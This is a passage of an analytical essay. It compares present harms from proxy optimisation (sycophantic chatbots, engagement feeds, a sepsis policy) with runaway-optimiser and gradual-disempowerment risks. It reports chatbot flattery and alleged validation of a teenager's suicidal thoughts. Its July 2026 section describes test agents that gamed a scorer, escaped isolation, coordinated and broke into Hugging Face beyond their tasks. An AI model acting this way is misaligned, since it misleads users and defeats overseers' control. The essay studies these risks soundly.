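Health and wellness was the largest category in Anthropic's sample, at 27% of the conversations about personal guidance. People asked about topics such as medication doses and infant care, and some said they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The company found unusually high rates of sycophancy only in relationships and spirituality, so flattery may be less common in health advice. But one wrong answer about a dose can do more harm than many flattering answers about a text message, especially if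 no doctor will correct it.

Emotional support is a harder case because feeling better is part of the benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal problems with one version of a chatbot (sycophantic, neutral or challenging) or had none. Compared with people who had the neutral version, those with the sycophantic one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, but reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

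That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and their general emotional well-being was no different. The trial therefore doesn't show that flattery isolates people, but it does show that ratings collected after each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic version and missed a possible harm outside the chat. Similarly, pupils' practice scores in the Turkish school experiment did not reveal the harm from unrestricted GPT-4.

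*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' conversations with Claude that a classifier had flagged as possibly undermining the user's judgement. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Such conversations were rare among the 1.5 million analysed, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. Still, training a chatbot on these ratings alone could make them more common.

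Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal dispute. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harm this could do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. If that holds more widely, companies will have to change the models.

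### Lawsuits

Some families have sued chatbot companies over much graver harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had caused a harmful emotional dependence in him and that the company had failed to protect children. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by his death and had added safety measures. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

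In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot explain what ChatGPT wrote to him. To blame a death on training for user approval, a court would need evidence that this training produced the chatbot's replies and that a differently trained chatbot's replies would have made the death less likely.

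## How these harms differ from a runaway optimiser

A social media feed that promotes outrage and a hypothetical AI that turns the Earth into paperclips both increase a quantity someone chose to measure, and both harm something the measure leaves out. Whether today's harms are evidence about future catastrophes depends on how much else the two have in common.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the paperclip scenario a *decisive* risk. It has a single identifiable cause, arrives abruptly, and either kills everyone or leaves civilisation unable to recover. She notes that such scenarios have mostly relied on RL's model of an agent acting on an environment, while research on social harms covers many other kinds of software. She suggests this is one reason the two fields have grown apart.

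### Three cases on seven points

The table compares the runaway optimiser with the sepsis policy that withheld treatment from the sickest patients, a feed ranked by engagement, and the GPT-4o update.

| | Runaway optimiser | Sepsis policy | Engagement feed | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Better than people at almost everything that brings power | A look-up table built from hospital records | Predictions of clicks, comments and shares | Fluent conversation |
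| Range of actions | Anything it can find a way to do | 25 combinations of doses | Choosing and ordering posts | Writing replies |
| Source of the error | A mis-stated goal | Too few records of untreated severe cases | Engagement stands in for users' interests | Changes that OpenAI believes weakened its main reward signal |
| Visibility | Perhaps hidden until too late | Clear to a doctor, but not from the records | Clearer in company data than to any one user | Missed by most launch tests, obvious within days |
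| Speed | Abrupt | Hours or days per patient, if anyone had used it | Months or years | Days |
| Reversibility | None | Complete, since no patient received it | Partial | Old model restored in about a day |
| Who can stop it | Nobody | Researchers and doctors | The company, and more slowly courts and regulators | OpenAI |

The clearest difference is in the range of actions. The sepsis policy could choose only among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, none of which would prevent a researcher from deleting it. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. His argument applies only to a system that can take such actions and can work out that they would help. More training on the same task would not have given the sepsis policy either ability.

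A feed has only a few actions, but it repeats them for hundreds of millions of people, so the total harm can still be large. According to Kasirzadeh, researchers usually separate social risks from existential ones by how far the damage spreads and whether society can recover. By that test, all three cases are social risks. A patient's death is irreversible, but the hospital can still change the policy before it affects the next patient.

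### Where the contrast fails

The row on who can stop the system is misleading for feeds, because a company that is able to change its feed may have no reason to do so. Facebook can technically go back to showing posts in chronological order, and it did so for some users in the 2020 election experiment. But Zuckerberg reportedly did not want to extend a change that had reduced false content but also materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

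Competition can keep a feed running even if its managers would prefer a better one. As an invented example, suppose two rival platforms each get 50 minutes a day from a user, and each platform's managers would give up five of those minutes for a healthier feed. A platform that switches alone loses ten minutes to its rival, so neither switches. If both switched, each would lose only two minutes and both sets of managers would be happier, but either platform could then gain twelve minutes by switching back.

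*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, compares this kind of problem to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. Dependence can make a system even harder to control. Critch and Russell describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. A hospital that let its staff's skills lapse after adopting treatment software would depend on the software in a similar but milder way.

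People may also be unable to supervise a system that they could easily switch off. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that human oversight is fairly simple when software supports one identifiable decision, such as a doctor's choice of drug. It is much harder when an RL system makes hundreds of small decisions in a short time and keeps learning. Suppose a feed chooses 100 posts a day for each of 400 million people, or 40 billion posts in total. A reviewer who checked one every ten seconds for eight hours would check 2,880, so checking them all would take about 14 million reviewers. Companies can instead check samples, watch overall trends or set limits in advance, but they have to know what to look for.

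Switching off the software doesn't always undo its effects. People who tried X's algorithmic feed, for example, would have kept following the accounts it led them to follow. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that couldn't undo anything people had already done on the withdrawn version's advice.

### The continuity argument

Some researchers think present harms are early, weak instances of the runaway problem. *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is an influential account of how ordinary proxies could lead to disaster. The argument from today's systems can be set out in five premises and a conclusion.

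1. Designers reward what they can measure, which only partly matches what people want.
2. Past some point, getting more of what they measure means getting less of the rest.
3. Machine learning improves software's ability to raise measured quantities faster than people improve their ability to measure what they want.
4. Because the results look good on those measures, people hand over more decisions to the software.
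5. By the time the damage is plain, people can no longer take those decisions back.
6. A harmful feed and a machine that ends human control are therefore the same failure at different strengths.

Premise 1 describes the feed well and probably describes the GPT-4o update. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarises Christiano's account with the example of a system trained to "maximise positive feedback from your operator", which is close to what the thumbs-up signal rewarded. The premise does not describe the sepsis policy, whose error came from inadequate records. A perfect reward would not have corrected that error, so the policy is a poor early example of the runaway problem, even though its advice was alarming.

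Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems support premise 2 under stated conditions. Russell has suggested that a proxy could also go wrong if a feed built to maximise clicks made its users more predictable. Suppose a user wants news half the time and music the other half, in no detectable pattern. A feed that shows one item at a time can match what the user wants 50% of the time. If the feed changed the user's tastes so that they wanted news 90% of the time, it could match them 90% of the time, though each match would be worth no more to the user than before.

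A feed that changes its users is closer to a runaway optimiser than it may seem. In the University of Oxford's example, an agent rewarded for human smiles glues a photograph over its camera. A feed's reward comes from the user's clicks, so changing the user is a similar way to change the reward signal. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon feed did this to simulated users, whose tastes the researchers had designed to be movable. The experiments on real feeds did not test for this effect.

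Much of the argument depends on premise 3, which has the least evidence behind it. It is easier to measure whether somebody has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to work out what is true, and easier to measure a fall in reported crime than a fall in crime. But human institutions also pursue easy measures, as schools do when they teach to a test. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, restates Christiano's claim as a relative one, that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions.

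The cases in medicine, social media and education do not settle whether that is true. The April update suggests that the tests meant to check a new reward can quickly become inadequate. But a video platform has trained its recommendations on satisfaction questionnaires, and Anthropic has trained Claude against written principles instead of users' approval. Both are still proxies, though they show that developers can also improve what they measure.

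In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, the RL researcher Nathan Lambert gives a reason to expect the gap to widen first online. Robots learn slowly because physical movement is slow compared with electronics. Engineers also train many robots in simulators, and some tricks that exploit a simulator's flaws fail in the real world. Software that chooses videos or handles email lacks that protection because it can learn in the same digital setting that people use. Lambert adds that an action can slightly raise the reward while greatly affecting something the reward doesn't include.

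There is some evidence that people follow software's advice, as premise 4 requires. In the sepsis experiment, seeing a recommendation made physicians more likely to choose it, but they still usually chose something else, so they were far from handing over the decision. Clarke's summary, by contrast, describes a later world where AI systems run companies and enforce the law, and most people are at first much richer than today.

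Nothing in the three cases supports premise 5. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workers would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change. OpenAI, by contrast, had an older model ready and restored it without interference from the new one.

### Where the argument leads

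Even if all five premises are true, the result may not be the paperclip story. Christiano described two kinds of failure. In one, software pursues easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the other, training produces systems that try to gain influence and eventually come into conflict with people.

In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that a badly specified goal alone would probably not lead an AI to kill people in the short term. Developers could train it to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Those videos would still look fine when society had gone badly wrong, and people could see the problem only by understanding facts beyond their comprehension. He thought the danger of an AI killing everyone came from goals it had acquired during training that differed from the ones its designers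 had specified.

A feed that maximises clicks is therefore a fair early example of people losing the ability to steer, but not of a system that seeks influence for itself. The second problem may soon follow the first. Carl Shulman, another commenter, complained that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a future without AI-controlled armies. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, and said he expected robots to take over soon after people lose the ability to steer. He also said that, in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

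### Objections

Present feeds, tutors and treatment policies do not seek power, which weakens the step from premises 1–5 to the conclusion. Their available actions do not include acquiring money or computers, and researchers have not shown that any of them resisted replacement. Making a click predictor more accurate doesn't turn it into a system that plans for its own survival. A defender of the continuity argument can reply that companies are now building agents that can take a much wider range of actions, so the safety that came from limited actions may not last. That reply is reasonable, but it rests on evidence about the new agents rather than on the behaviour of feeds.

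Business incentives also explain much of the harm. Facebook's managers chose how many points a comment earned and kept most of those points after staff had reported the side effects. A feed that did exactly what its owner wanted could still harm its users, and one that optimised more closely for the owner's goals might harm them more. Where an owner accepts the harm, the remedy comes mainly from courts, regulators and competitors, because a better reward helps only if the owner uses it.

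This objection applies less well to the other cases. The researchers behind the sepsis policy had nothing to sell, and OpenAI withdrew its update as soon as it judged the product worse. Optimisation and business incentives can also work together. When a manager wants more watch time, a learning system can find far more ways to increase it than the manager could by hand.

Predicting large failures from small ones is also risky. We know about the GPT-4o update because people noticed it and corrected it. The runaway argument concerns failures that people can't correct, so a record of successful corrections is weak evidence that correction will always succeed, and a long list of minor failures is likewise weak evidence that a major one is coming. Both predictions assume that a relationship seen over the observed range continues outside it, and under the extremal form of Goodhart's law it may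 not.

Each premise also adds doubt. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%.

Shulman had a different reason to doubt that harms from feeds would grow steadily into disaster. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's "click-maximization manipulation", while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly all control over their future. If he is right, we can infer little about the eventual outcome from the present level of harm, and it matters more whether people keep the ability to reverse it. His argument assumes that people with that ability would use it, which the history of Facebook's ranking formula makes less certain.

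### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that used software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The test was meant to measure how well they could exploit software weaknesses, and an automated program was to score the results.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible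 because of unintended flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

That motive connects the incident with the harms in feeds and chatbots. The score was a proxy for skill, and the agents tried to raise it without demonstrating the skill. As far as the investigators could tell, they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, because it seemed to offer clues about a test. The case would be much closer to Bostrom's story if they had wanted the company's data or computers for some larger plan.

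The agents' range of actions, however, was much closer to that of a runaway optimiser. They treated a restriction as another problem to solve, as Omohundro had predicted, and gathered information and helpers as means to an end. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others, which does not fit a simple picture of each agent maximising its own score.

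| | How the incident compares |
|---|---|
| Capability needed | Skilled hacking and coordination, far beyond a feed but well short of superintelligence |
| Range of actions | Wide, and wider than OpenAI intended |
| Source of the error | Agents pursued a passing score instead of the intended work |
| Visibility | Investigators could reconstruct most of it afterwards |
| Speed | Days |
| Reversibility | The attack ended, though the break-in had already happened |
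| Who can stop it | OpenAI could end the runs, but its barriers had not contained the agents |

The attack's end is only weak evidence of human control. It wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped then. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Whittlestone and colleagues had expected this kind of oversight problem from systems that make many decisions quickly.

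The investigation weakens the claim that present AI systems never pursue the kinds of intermediate goals described in the runaway argument. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it doesn't establish how far RL produced this behaviour. It also doesn't show that a tutor or a feed would do anything similar.

It is less clear how much the Hugging Face attack should raise our estimate of a catastrophe. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Both are reasons to doubt that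 people will contain the next such group of agents, but neither shows that those agents would seek power for its own sake.

### Small harms that add up

A catastrophe might happen without a runaway optimiser. Kasirzadeh proposes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to serious harm.

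Her example, set in 2040, combines manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, lost jobs and rights violations. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people stop trusting the information they receive, and governments cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. All of this can happen without any AI system having it as a goal or controlling the others.

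*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual way for people to lose influence. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might have little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion.

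This could happen without anyone mis-stating a goal, because each company could get exactly the software it asked for while competition pushed all of them to reduce human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish people losing relative influence while still living well from people becoming unable to meet their basic needs. They regard permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

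Kulveit and colleagues say that ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. Software that creates and spreads ideas without human help could weaken this limit on harmful ideas. They also say that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that more capable AI could exploit people's weaknesses faster than people learn to resist. In education, they expect less investment in learning skills that people think AI will soon replace. The Turkish pupils who did worse after practising with unrestricted GPT-4 show how relying on AI can reduce learning, but not that people will stop investing in it.

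On several of the seven points, accumulative risk resembles neither of the original pictures. *TASRA* describes a scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and slowly stop serving people, although no single company set out to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread over many agents and non-linear, so the damage need not grow in proportion to its causes. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after the AI systems are built, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met, so correcting one system's reward would not be enough.

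### Whether small harms accumulate

Small harms add up to a weaker society only if they last or something keeps renewing them. In the experiments on feeds, the extra anger caused by hostile posts had disappeared by the final survey, but changes in whom people followed could keep affecting what they saw.

A small change in how well institutions respond to these harms can determine whether a society becomes vulnerable to collapse. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and a serious shock would destroy the society once resilience falls below 40. If AI removes three points a year and people restore two, resilience falls to 40 in 60 years. If people restore three, it stays at 100.

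Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would limit them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, protest and change laws, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He accepts that the two accounts improve on older ones by including politics, culture and the economy, but thinks they still overstate how much technology drives events.

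This criticism is strong but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries, and she describes a society's ability to correct itself as declining rather than absent. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure in one area would spread to the others and make resistance harder. But neither work estimates how strong the corrections would be, and their strength decides the outcome in the invented example.

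Companies have corrected some of these harms, but sometimes slowly. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, while Facebook took more than two years after its 2018 change to stop rewarding angry reactions. Courts and European regulators have started to act on the design of feeds, but appeals and final decisions are still to come. Critch and Russell wrote in 2023 that American technology companies followed their own policies on interactive algorithms with little outside oversight.

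Opposition to AI may not make the future safe either. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. In his view, conflict over AI could redirect or reverse its development, but could also cause some of the worst disruption.

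Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the rapid worldwide effects of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence for a collapse without recovery, because societies largely recovered from it.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to make predictions. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it makes the account more realistic, and she calls for monitoring and simulations. That plan is sensible, but the hypothesis will remain hard to test until somebody specifies what to monitor and how much damage would count as critical.

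### Separate debates about risk

People who study existential risks and people who study social harms often work separately. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". She argues that this separation leaves gaps in how governments and companies manage risk, because assessments of immediate harm rarely consider what that harm might lead to over time.

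The separation also feeds a worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Whether they do depends on how readers and policymakers respond, so it can't be settled by arguments about the causes of catastrophe. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, though, some of the same work would address both concerns. For example, measuring how far a feed shifts its users' tastes, and whether the shift lasts after they leave, would help protect those users and test whether such harms build up.
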